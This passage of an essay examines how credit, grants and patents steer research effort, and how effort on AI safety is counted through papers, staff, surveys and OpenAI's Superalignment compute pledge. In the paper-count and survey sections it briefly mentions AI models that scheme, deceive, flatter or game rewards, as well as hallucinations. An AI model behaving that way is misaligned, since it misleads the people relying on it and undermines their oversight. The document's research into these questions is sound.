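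Credit drew researchers to the proteins that mattered most, as defenders of the priority rule would hope. This is partly reassuring for anyone who worries that important problems will be neglected, but researchers also hurried most over the proteins where careful work was most valuable. An unsolved protein is also an unusually convenient problem, because everyone agrees on what a solution looks like, software can grade it, and researchers can guess the protein's importance beforehand. We can therefore infer little from this result about problems that nobody has stated precisely.

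Later teams repaired much of the damage. Hill and Stein found that the best version of each structure deposited since then closed about three quarters of the gap that they attribute to racing. But an improved version took about three years to appear on average, and it usually required a new crystal and experiment, at roughly $100,000 per structure. They estimated the total cost since the archive opened in 1971 at $1.9 billion to $5.5 billion in their draft, and widened the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in the published version of *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025). The total depends heavily on which later deposits count as repairs. In the draft, the share ranged from 13% to 40% of all structures, and some of that work would probably have happened anyway as equipment improved.

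Structural biologists once avoided these races by custom. When a scientist announced that they had crystallised a protein, others usually left it alone. Competition therefore ended after crystallisation, the risky step, and the winner could take as long as necessary to build the model. In effect, a researcher could own an unsolved problem for a while, which patents do not allow. As the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, structural biologists stopped following the custom, and they are now secretive about what they are working on.

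### What losing a race costs

How much a scientist should hurry depends on how much credit they would lose by coming second. Theorists often assume that the loser gets nothing. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the loss using 1,611 races in the same archive between 1999 and 2017. In each race, at least two teams had independently uploaded the same structure before either result became public. Since all the teams had finished, they differed mainly in whose result came out first. The order was hard to predict, though not random, and little-known laboratories sometimes beat famous ones.

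The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. They still received about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Most of the citation gap came from publishing in a lesser journal. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only about 4%.

The effect on careers was more serious. Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and newcomers received 34% fewer. Reputation also affected how credit was divided. A well-known laboratory that beat an unknown one received 65% of the citations, while an unknown laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

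Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen to a paper that was ready to submit.

| | What scientists expected | What the archive shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

People respond to the rewards they expect, so some of the rushing may come from a mistaken fear, which would be easier to correct than a real penalty. *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief that Hill and Stein wrote for SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, reports that several journals have also promised to consider papers that a rival has just beaten to publication.

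The 21% estimate applies only to teams that were beaten at the very end of a project. A group that sees a rival's paper halfway through its own project can change the question or add more analysis, and Hill and Stein found that such groups took 1.4 years longer to finish. The archive has no record of people who never started a project because a larger laboratory might finish first.

### What it costs to move a scientist

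When credit doesn't draw researchers to a problem, a funder can try money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects. It also sets aside $2 million to $3 million at a time for narrow topics that its staff choose, such as brain tumours in children, and invites proposals. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on.

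Myers compared the wording of each invitation with the scientists' earlier publications to see how far each person would have to move from their earlier work, then looked at who applied. Among about 140,000 potential applicants, the chance that a given scientist would apply in response to a given invitation was about 1 in 1,800. Scientists responded to larger sums, but far more to familiarity with the topic. Being in the closest 1% to a topic raised the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile, according to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article.

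Myers used these choices to estimate how much extra funding would make up for a less familiar topic. Scientists would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to accept a topic one standard deviation further from their own. That distance is small enough that most outsiders would call the work on either topic the same job. The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For that scientist, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV.

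The dollar figures vary between versions of the work. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the price of a one-standard-deviation change at an extra $1 million a year. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) gives about $4 million for a 30% change in a scientist's work. The abstract of the published article states only that a small change takes a substantial amount of funding.

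The $1 million a year and the $4 million are closer than they look, because the $4 million plausibly covers a whole grant. If four times the money means an extra $1 million a year, the scientist started with about $330,000 a year. The appendix includes a sample of awards that averaged about $400,000 in the first year, including overheads, and $1.9 million in total, so they lasted a little under five years. An extra $1 million a year for that long comes to between $4 million and $5 million. The match is uncertain because a 30% change and one standard deviation need not be the same distance. The fourfold ratio is safer to use than either dollar figure, because it appears in both the draft and the published appendix.

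Myers also measured the effect of winning a grant by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. He concludes that a lasting change of direction may take much larger sums. A temporary change may be enough for a problem that can be solved in five years, but one that takes twenty would need continued funding.

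His estimate probably includes more than the cost of learning a new subject. NIH staff told him they use the invitations to fill gaps in what scientists propose unprompted, so some of the topics may have been unpopular for other reasons. Someone trying to get a neglected problem solved would have to pay researchers enough to make up for both its distance from their current work and its unpopularity.

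Switching costs increase the subsidy a company needs to take on a new problem. In the earlier example, a grant of 7 was enough for a company to break even on problem B, the deeper fault, which cost 10 to attempt. If its researchers first had to spend 20 learning the subject, the grant would have to be 27. It is therefore cheapest to fund people who already work on related problems, but for a new kind of problem there may be no such people. Myers found almost no funding that pays scientists just to change subject.

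Paying to direct research need not be wasteful. In a draft, Myers found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal. The published article is more favourable to directed research, because scientists who pursue targeted grants appear to be more productive, which may more than cover the extra expense.

### Trials that finish sooner

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams used cancer drugs to test whether companies turn down slow projects. A company normally has to show that a drug helps patients live longer. That may take only a year or two if the patients are close to death, but it can take more than a decade if they have an early cancer that most people survive for ten years.

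A long trial delays the payoff, which discourages companies that want quick returns, and it leaves less time to sell the drug under patent. Companies usually file for a patent before trials begin, and the patent lasts twenty years from filing. A drug that reaches the market three years after filing has seventeen years of protected sales, while one that takes fifteen years has five. American law restores only part of the lost time.

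Budish and colleagues matched a registry of clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for each type and stage of cancer. They found about 17,000 trials for patients whose cancer had returned and about 500 for preventing cancer. Types and stages with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials.

Evidence from blood cancers helps to rule out other explanations for counts like these, such as dying patients wanting new drugs more urgently or late cancers being easier to study. For several blood cancers, regulators have long accepted an earlier sign of success, such as the disappearance of cancer cells from the blood and bone marrow, so companies need not wait to count deaths. Companies did not avoid the blood cancers with long survival in the same way. Publicly funded trials, whose sponsors do not depend on patents, also leaned less towards short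 projects than private ones did. Hill and Stein's comparison with the genomics groups similarly uses researchers who were less exposed to the incentive being studied.

All six cancer prevention drugs that US regulators had approved also fit the pattern, since each had either relied on an earlier measure of success or received public money for its trials.

"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?" estimates that American cancer patients diagnosed in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because companies neglected drugs that take a long time to test. The estimate rests on a large assumption, that other cancers would have attracted as much research as blood cancers if companies could have used a quicker test. The study also doesn't separate how much of the bias against long trials comes from impatience and how much from patents, which call for different remedies. A longer patent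 would help with the patent problem but do much less to change an impatient company's choices. A purchase guarantee for a medicine increases the payoff but doesn't make it arrive sooner.

Measuring success sooner lets researchers be rewarded sooner, but the early measure may be the wrong one. A drug can shrink tumours without prolonging patients' lives. Machine learning benchmarks carry the same risk, but they let a researcher show progress in an afternoon on a fault that might take years to appear in use.

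### Grants that forgive failure

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding academic biologists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). A standard NIH grant pays for a described project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails will struggle to renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, chooses people instead of projects. It appoints them for five years, is lenient at the first review, and gradually winds down support for anyone it drops.

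The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked mostly on NIH grants. It gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled the appointees'. After appointment, the institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group would predict, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, and the keywords on their work shifted towards newer subjects.

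The combination of more hits and more flops is consistent with scientists taking bigger risks, and with Wu's model of contracts that tolerate early failure. But the institute tries to pick the most promising people in the country, and the study could match scientists only on their records. The institute also gives its scientists prestige and much more money, so the study measures the effect of the whole package, and tolerance of early failure may account for only part of it.

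Longer grants may not work as well for everyone. In a survey experiment, economists asked research professors across the United States how they would use hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. With longer grants, the professors planned to work more slowly but, on average, not to take more risks, although those with tenure did. With larger grants, they planned to explore less and build more on what they already had. These are only stated intentions, but they suggest that researchers who still need a permanent job will avoid risk even when grants are long.

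### From biomedicine to machine learning

Scientists outside protein research probably rush too. Hill and Stein surveyed 7,882 researchers in ten fields, and structural biologists rated the competition to publish first in their field slightly above "moderate". Cell biologists, immunologists and biochemists gave similar answers, and they agreed that colleagues sometimes sacrifice quality to be first.

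Machine learning projects are shorter than those in structural biology. Many take months, and researchers often post their results online before any journal or conference has reviewed them, so a team that loses a race has usually lost less work. Fixing rushed work is also easy when it only requires rerunning a program with better settings. It is much harder when a company must train a large model from scratch, which is more like growing a new crystal. I expect racing to waste less than in structural biology for small experiments and perhaps more for the largest ones.

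Switching subjects is probably easier, too. Someone who moves from image classifiers to language models keeps most of the mathematics and programming tools, whereas a biologist may need new instruments that cost over $100,000 each. Myers's dollar figures therefore should not be applied to machine learning, although his finding that familiarity matters more than money may well hold there.

The largest difference in AI is that companies employ many of the researchers. The scientists Myers and Azoulay studied choose their own subjects, so a funder has to offer them an incentive to switch. A manager can move an employee to a neglected problem, and the company pays for the retraining. These employees may also depend less on publishing first than the genomics groups did, but their employers race to release products. The cancer results apply only partly to these employers. An AI company can sell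 a model within months of training it and relies less on patents than a drug company does, so patent expiry hardly matters. Impatience could still matter when a fault takes years to appear.

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a $1 million machine learning prize to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings and kept others back to score the entries. Entrants competed only on accuracy, so an old method with better settings counted as much as an equally accurate new one.

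Much of the progress came from a simple method called matrix factorisation. It describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The method takes only a few lines to write down, but teams spent almost three years finding better ways to set it up and train it, and they published much of what they learned. A team that included Yehuda Koren won the prize in 2009.

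Researchers later did similar work on MovieLens 10M, a public set of ten million film ratings, with no prize on offer. They published papers that proposed a new method and showed that it beat existing methods, called baselines. They had good reason to tune the new method but little reason to tune the baselines, since a stronger baseline would make the new method look worse. For about five years, successive papers reported improvements.

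In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), Steffen Rendle, Li Zhang and Yehuda Koren reran the benchmark's baselines. With careful settings, plain matrix factorisation beat its own published scores and those of every newer method they compared it with. The apparent progress on the benchmark had come from comparing new methods with badly tuned old ones. The knowledge needed to tune the old methods had been public since the Netflix contest.

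The reward is a good explanation for the difference, but it may not be the only one. Netflix also offered a great deal of money, attracted thousands of teams and scored everyone on ratings they could not see, and nobody varied these features one at a time. Koren and his co-authors were also unusually skilled with the older methods, so an ordinary author might have tried honestly to tune them and failed.

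Other researchers soon found the same fault elsewhere in the field. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 recent neural network methods for recommendation. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods often beat six of those. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear one. These results concern methods from the 2010s and do not show how good recommender systems are today.

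The fault persisted after it was reported. Four years later, in *Everyone's a Winner!* (2023), Faisal Shehzad and Jannach showed that researchers could make almost any recommendation method look like the best by tuning it but not the baselines. They also found that recent papers often did not say whether or how the baselines had been tuned.

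## Where AI research effort goes, by counts, surveys and pledges

Studies of changed rewards show that researchers respond to incentives, but nobody keeps a record of how much work each hard problem in AI is getting now. The nearest substitute is a count of published papers, and several groups have made one.

### Safety papers at three conferences

A count published in 2026 covers the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main general conferences in machine learning. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general work on what AI can do. AI safety here means work on dangers from the most advanced models and from models that pursue the wrong aims.

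| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share rose about 25-fold, and nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 alone. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the timing fits the view that researchers start studying a product's faults once many people use it. The timing fits equally well with the view that researchers were responding to the public warnings about AI that prominent scientists signed in 2023, which had little to do with profit.

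The largest subfield was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training had 457. Another 298 papers were about resisting inputs designed to cause mistakes, and 286 were about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its faults. Only 34 were about models that scheme or deceive. Nine were about control, which means precautions that should work even if a model tries to get around them.

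Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The people who did the count searched each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. The number of papers with a link therefore rose by 145, and the number without one by 800. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, too few to change this conclusion.

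Hundreds of researchers are now writing safety papers, apparently without funding from any safety charity, which is good evidence for optimists. But some of the growth in safety papers may be relabelling. A researcher who trained models to follow instructions in 2020 might have called the work language modelling, and might call it alignment today. Companies also had commercial reasons to do much of this work.

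The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so the nine papers on control are a poor guide to how much work the subject gets. A language model also had to separate safety from reliability using only each paper's abstract, and the distinction is blurry. The researchers did not score how much each paper bears on a catastrophe, because they found that language models judge this badly and that human judges can contradict each other.

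### How the definition changes the answer

A much-quoted earlier figure comes from *The state of global AI safety research*, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). It put the number of safety articles published between 2017 and 2022 at about 30,000, or 2% of all AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Safety research roughly quadrupled over those years, but its share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research grew too.

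ETO defines safety broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, explanation and robustness that the conference count puts in other categories. Staff labelled example articles by hand and wrote simple rules, such as keyword searches, to find similar ones. They kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time, used them to label many more articles, and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier sometimes flags papers that have nothing to do with safety.

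The definition also excludes research agendas, and an article is less likely to qualify if it mainly reframes a problem or poses questions for later research. Such papers turn complaints into problems that people can work on, so ETO's figure captures little of the effort that goes into stating problems precisely.

The broad definition gives a smaller share (2%) than the narrow one (8.3%) partly because the two counts cover different years. From 2019 to 2022, only 114 of the 16,042 conference papers (0.7%) were about safety by the narrow definition, so the broad definition gave the larger share in roughly the same years. The two counts also divide by different totals. ETO divides by all English-language articles on AI, including many that apply existing methods to other subjects. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts articles on AI in medicine alone at nearly 200,000 between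 2019 and 2024, about a tenth of the total. Few of the people who wrote them would otherwise have worked on the faults of language models.

A third count covers generative AI, which produces text or images. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classes 1,178 of 9,439 papers from five companies and six American universities as research on safety and reliability.

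| Count | What counts as safety | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference count, 2019–2022 | Dangers from advanced or misaligned models | Papers at three conferences | 0.7% |
| Conference count, 2026 | The same | Papers at two of them | 8.3% |
| ETO, 2017–2022 | Also bias, explanation and robustness | All English-language AI articles | 2% |
| Strauss and colleagues, January 2020–March 2025 | Safety, reliability and related policy | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | 12% |

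People can quote 2% to make safety look neglected or 12% to make it look healthy. The share also varies by country. The news site Semafor reported ETO's finding that safety made up 5% of American authors' AI papers between 2017 and 2021, and 1% of Chinese authors' papers. Semafor also noted that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a major charitable funder of AI safety. Such a funder might welcome a small figure, but ETO defines safety broadly, which makes the figure larger.

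According to ETO, the average AI safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A few famous papers can raise an average a lot, and the best-known universities and companies write much of the safety research. Even so, these figures give little support to the idea that academics avoid safety because nobody cites it.

### Which faults companies study

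Strauss and colleagues asked whether companies study the harms their products cause once in use. Their sample covers papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between January 2020 and March 2025. They split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

By this measure, 16% of company papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers. Company research was most influential on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities were far more prominent in work on bias. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in use, and found them in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. The percentages in this table are their counts divided by each group's total output, 3,578 papers for the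 universities and 1,527 for the companies.

| Subject of the search | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and reward gaming | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
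| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Strauss and colleagues list hallucinations, which are plausible, confident and false statements by a language model, among the subjects that companies neglect. But by their own counts, companies published about twice as much as universities on accuracy, relative to their size, and about a third as much on misinformation. Low appropriability would predict this pattern, since customers who get a wrong answer complain to the company that sold it, while the victims of a phishing message written with the same model are usually not its customers. The evidence is limited to a few dozen papers and a keyword search that would miss an article on "truthful" models.

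Published papers are also a poor measure of what companies do. The number of papers from Google DeepMind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company was holding research back for competitive reasons. A method that makes a chatbot more reliable is worth more to a company if competitors don't have it, so papers probably understate company work most on the faults that are profitable to fix. The number of published papers on hallucination could fall in a year when companies worked on it more.

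Academic research on the faults of language models is also unevenly distributed. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on these models' limitations, finds that reasoning was the dominant topic in computational linguistics papers throughout the period it covers, while security remained marginal. Reasoning failures are convenient to study because a researcher can write puzzles with known answers and count how many a model gets right.

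### Whether AI research has narrowed

If researchers crowd into whatever is popular, as the model of "hot" problems predicts, AI research should become less varied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this on papers posted to a large preprint archive up to August 2020. A program identified topics from words that tend to occur together and estimated how much of each paper belonged to each one.

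One of the paper's measures adds up the squares of each topic's share of papers. If four topics have a quarter of the papers each, the sum is 0.25. If one topic has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is 0.52, so a higher sum means less variety. Another measure also includes how different the topics are from each other. By both measures, variety rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. Some versions of the analysis showed a decline at the end, but mostly the field had stopped broadening, which is a weaker finding than the paper's title suggests.

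Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors. The company papers were less varied on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, and on uses such as recommendations and advertising. They did less research on health and on the social effects of AI. But they were over-represented in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Some of the most prestigious American universities studied about as narrow a range of topics as Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for single institutions are very uncertain.

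A newer study suggests the change happened earlier. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) analysed 494,311 journal and conference papers from 1990 to 2021 and found that topics became more equal in size until about 2012 and less equal afterwards. They describe this as consistent with the earlier study, but Klinger and colleagues found that variety kept increasing for about five years after 2012. The source of the papers may explain the difference. Researchers had posted few AI papers to the preprint archive before 2012, and the range of topics there would widen as new groups started using it, even if the field as a whole was narrowing.

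Neither study covers the years since ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the wording of pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025, and describes computer science as converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Variety in physics and mathematics hardly changed. Much of the similarity between papers came from their format, such as stock phrases, so wording is a rough guide to what people study.

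*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked individual topics through 80,814 papers at five conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all papers grew from under 4% in 2022 to about 19% in 2025. Over the same three years, the number of papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 to 2,101.

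In biomedicine, Myers estimated that it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to move scientists a short way from their usual subject. In machine learning, a fifth of papers shifted to a previously minor topic within three years, which supports the guess that switching is easier there. Some of that shift came from new researchers, since the five conferences accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Papers without the language-model keyword also nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to about 16,100, so a problem can lose share in a growing field even as more people work on it.

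### What researchers say deserves more work

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. All had recently published at one of six leading venues, and they made up 15% of those invited. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on AI risk, the organisers paid participants and told them little about the subject beforehand. Only about a tenth said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

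Of the 1,329 respondents who answered a question on priorities, 70% thought that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. In the year of the survey, 1.5% of papers at three of the same venues were about safety. However, a researcher could favor more safety research without intending to do any, or without saying what other research should shrink to make room for it.

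Another set of questions came closer to testing that. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Most respondents (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

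Researchers who identify a problem but don't invest in it may be acting rationally. If a problem is very hard, a year's work on it may achieve little. Respondents also did not expect machines to have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task until 2047, so some may have thought it was too early to start. However, their judgments of difficulty were unreliable. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, and AI has since solved several such problems.

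In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters and hides the variety of their concerns by asking them for the probability of human extinction. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to answer an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They report a response rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

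Only 3% named a risk to human existence. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) came up most often. Alignment and control got 4%, as did poor performance, including hallucinations. Grace and colleagues had found that between 38% and 51% of their respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Both results can be true, because someone may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name fraud when asked for a single worry. But the two results would support very different budgets, so a funder who wants to follow researchers' opinions first has to decide which question to ask.

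O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which informed the association's 2025 report on the future of the field. In the survey, 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing human-level general intelligence, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce such intelligence. Models have improved much since then, so members might answer differently now. In the same year, nearly a fifth of papers at the five conferences were about language models, the main product of scaling. The survey and the conferences drew on different people, but researchers may well work on an approach they doubt if it offers them jobs and publications.

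These surveys ask about safety in general, while *Expert Survey*, from 2025, asked 53 specialists about 105 separate research areas. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the areas they knew for importance, meaning how likely the work was to reduce harm, and for how much progress $10 million could buy. Areas related to early warning scored especially well, including tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking and deception, and better oversight of AI agents. Because there were few specialists and most rated only some of the areas, each area's score depends on a small number of opinions.

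Ranking problems by both importance and ease of progress tends to put hard ones low. If a funder multiplies the two ratings, a problem with 5 for importance and 2 for ease scores 10, while one with 3.5 and 4 scores 14. This method makes sense for one funder with $10 million to spend, but if every funder uses it, nobody pays for the first problem. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular, reports this tension. Many of the most important priorities were also among the hardest to carry out and needed governments or several companies to act together. The most cost-effective ones were more basic, such as shared tools and agreed ways of responding to incidents.

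### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Companies sometimes announce how much they will put into a problem. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute here means the specialised chips used to train and run models.

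Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work, that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for chips even though the team's allocation never came close to the promised 20%.

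The reports come from one side of a dispute, and outsiders cannot check them against OpenAI's records. The promise would have been hard to check in any case, and OpenAI could have kept it even as the team's share of its chips shrank to almost nothing. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and its capacity then tripled each year. A fifth of what it had "secured to date" would be 20 units, only about 2% of the 900 units it would have two years later. OpenAI could also have counted the 20% as a total to spread over four years.

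Teams inside a company compete for chips, and a team that improves the next product can point to revenue. OpenAI had described the problem in some detail and put two of its best-known researchers in charge, but by these accounts the work stalled because the company didn't invest enough effort in it. The episode shows that a pledge is closer to identifying a problem than to investing in it until somebody can measure what the company delivers. OpenAI did still pay for some research of this kind, since it went on publishing alignment work from other teams.

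### Safety staff and money

Staff counts avoid some of the problems with pledges, but they depend just as much on definitions. *2022 report launch* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), which announced the authors' yearly review of AI, gives about 300 safety researchers at large AI laboratories, up from under 100 in the previous year's edition. For the field as a whole, *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference work by EA Crux Project, gives about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, 650 in 2023, 900 in 2024 and 1,100 in 2025, based on a tally of organisations that describe their work as AI safety. The same page cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of several thousand people, which includes researchers at the main laboratories and in academia.

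Between 2022 and 2025, safety staff grew 2.75-fold by the first of these tallies, while safety papers at the three conferences grew more than 15-fold. Staff are unlikely to have become five or six times as productive. The difference fits the finding that most new safety papers came from people outside the specialist organisations, many of whom probably spend only part of their time on safety.

Figures for a single laboratory often come from people who have left it. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of very capable future systems, and that departures had cut the group to about 16. His figure excludes people who stop current models from giving harmful answers. A company would include them in its own count.

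Money is harder to trace because a developer's accounts don't normally separate safety research from other research, and a single experiment can serve both. The conference papers do show where outside money comes from. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, while the next largest charitable funder appears in 10. Charitably funded safety research therefore depends heavily on one organisation's view of which problems matter.

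### What papers, staff and computing power leave out

The three measures can rank the same two projects in opposite orders. Suppose ten people spend two years on a new way to detect deception in models and fail. They have used 20 years of labour and perhaps many chips, and they may have nothing to publish. Meanwhile, a student spends a year testing existing models for bias and writes four papers. The first project is much larger by staff or computing power, but a count of papers would omit it if it published nothing.

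Counting papers favours short projects that succeed. Staff counts include people whose work fails or stays secret, but they count someone who trains models the same as someone who writes policy documents. Computing power mostly reflects how expensive the experiments are, so this measure gives almost no weight to a mathematician working on a promising idea with a laptop. A company can also raise its safety figures on any of the three measures by labelling more of its work as safety.

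None of these measures shows how many people work on the part of a problem that blocks a solution. Without that number, one can't judge how hard a problem is from how long it has gone unsolved. A large effort can go almost entirely into other parts of the problem, or into approaches that fail. Research on adversarial examples, for instance, has produced a great many papers but little progress.

Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check, shows how this can happen. It accounts for 164 of the conference papers. Researchers usually test methods on questions whose answers they already know, because otherwise they couldn't score the results. That is a sensible way to begin, but the central difficulty is supervising AI when the answer isn't known. The field could publish many good papers before anyone tried a method under that condition. To see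 whether that has happened, someone has to follow one problem over the years and read what people tried.

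## Three machine learning problems and when effort reached them

A reader can learn from a good history of a problem when it was diagnosed, when it first received serious funding and when it was fixed, and can often work out why the funding came when it did.

The main weakness of such histories is selection bias. People write about solved problems and forget the ones researchers dropped. Suppose researchers named 100 problems in 1990 and had solved 20 by 2020. If historians wrote up 18 of the solved problems and 4 of the unsolved ones, 18 of the 22 histories (82%) would end in success, although researchers had solved only 20% of the problems. The three problems in this section are also a biased sample because they are all famous, although one is still unsolved after more than 35 years.

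### Training deep networks

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple curve. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would alter the error. The program changes each weight in proportion to its gradient.

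The calculation multiplies the gradient by another factor at each layer on the way back. In the 1980s many researchers used a curve called the logistic function, whose slope is never more than 0.25. If the weights neither enlarge nor shrink the signal, at most a quarter of the gradient remains after each layer, and at most 0.25^10, or about one millionth, remains after 10 layers. The first layers therefore hardly learn, and the later ones have to work with their output. If every factor is 2 instead, the gradient is 1,024 times larger after 10 layers, and training becomes unstable.

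Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, worked this out in his 1991 diploma thesis. Wikipedia's article *Vanishing gradient problem* credits him with formally identifying why early attempts to train deep networks had so little success. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio and two co-authors reached a similar result for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, so that each step acts like another layer. They found that ordinary training did badly even on a task that only required the network to remember how a noisy sequence had begun. They also proved that such a network cannot both store information robustly and learn efficiently from gradients over long stretches.

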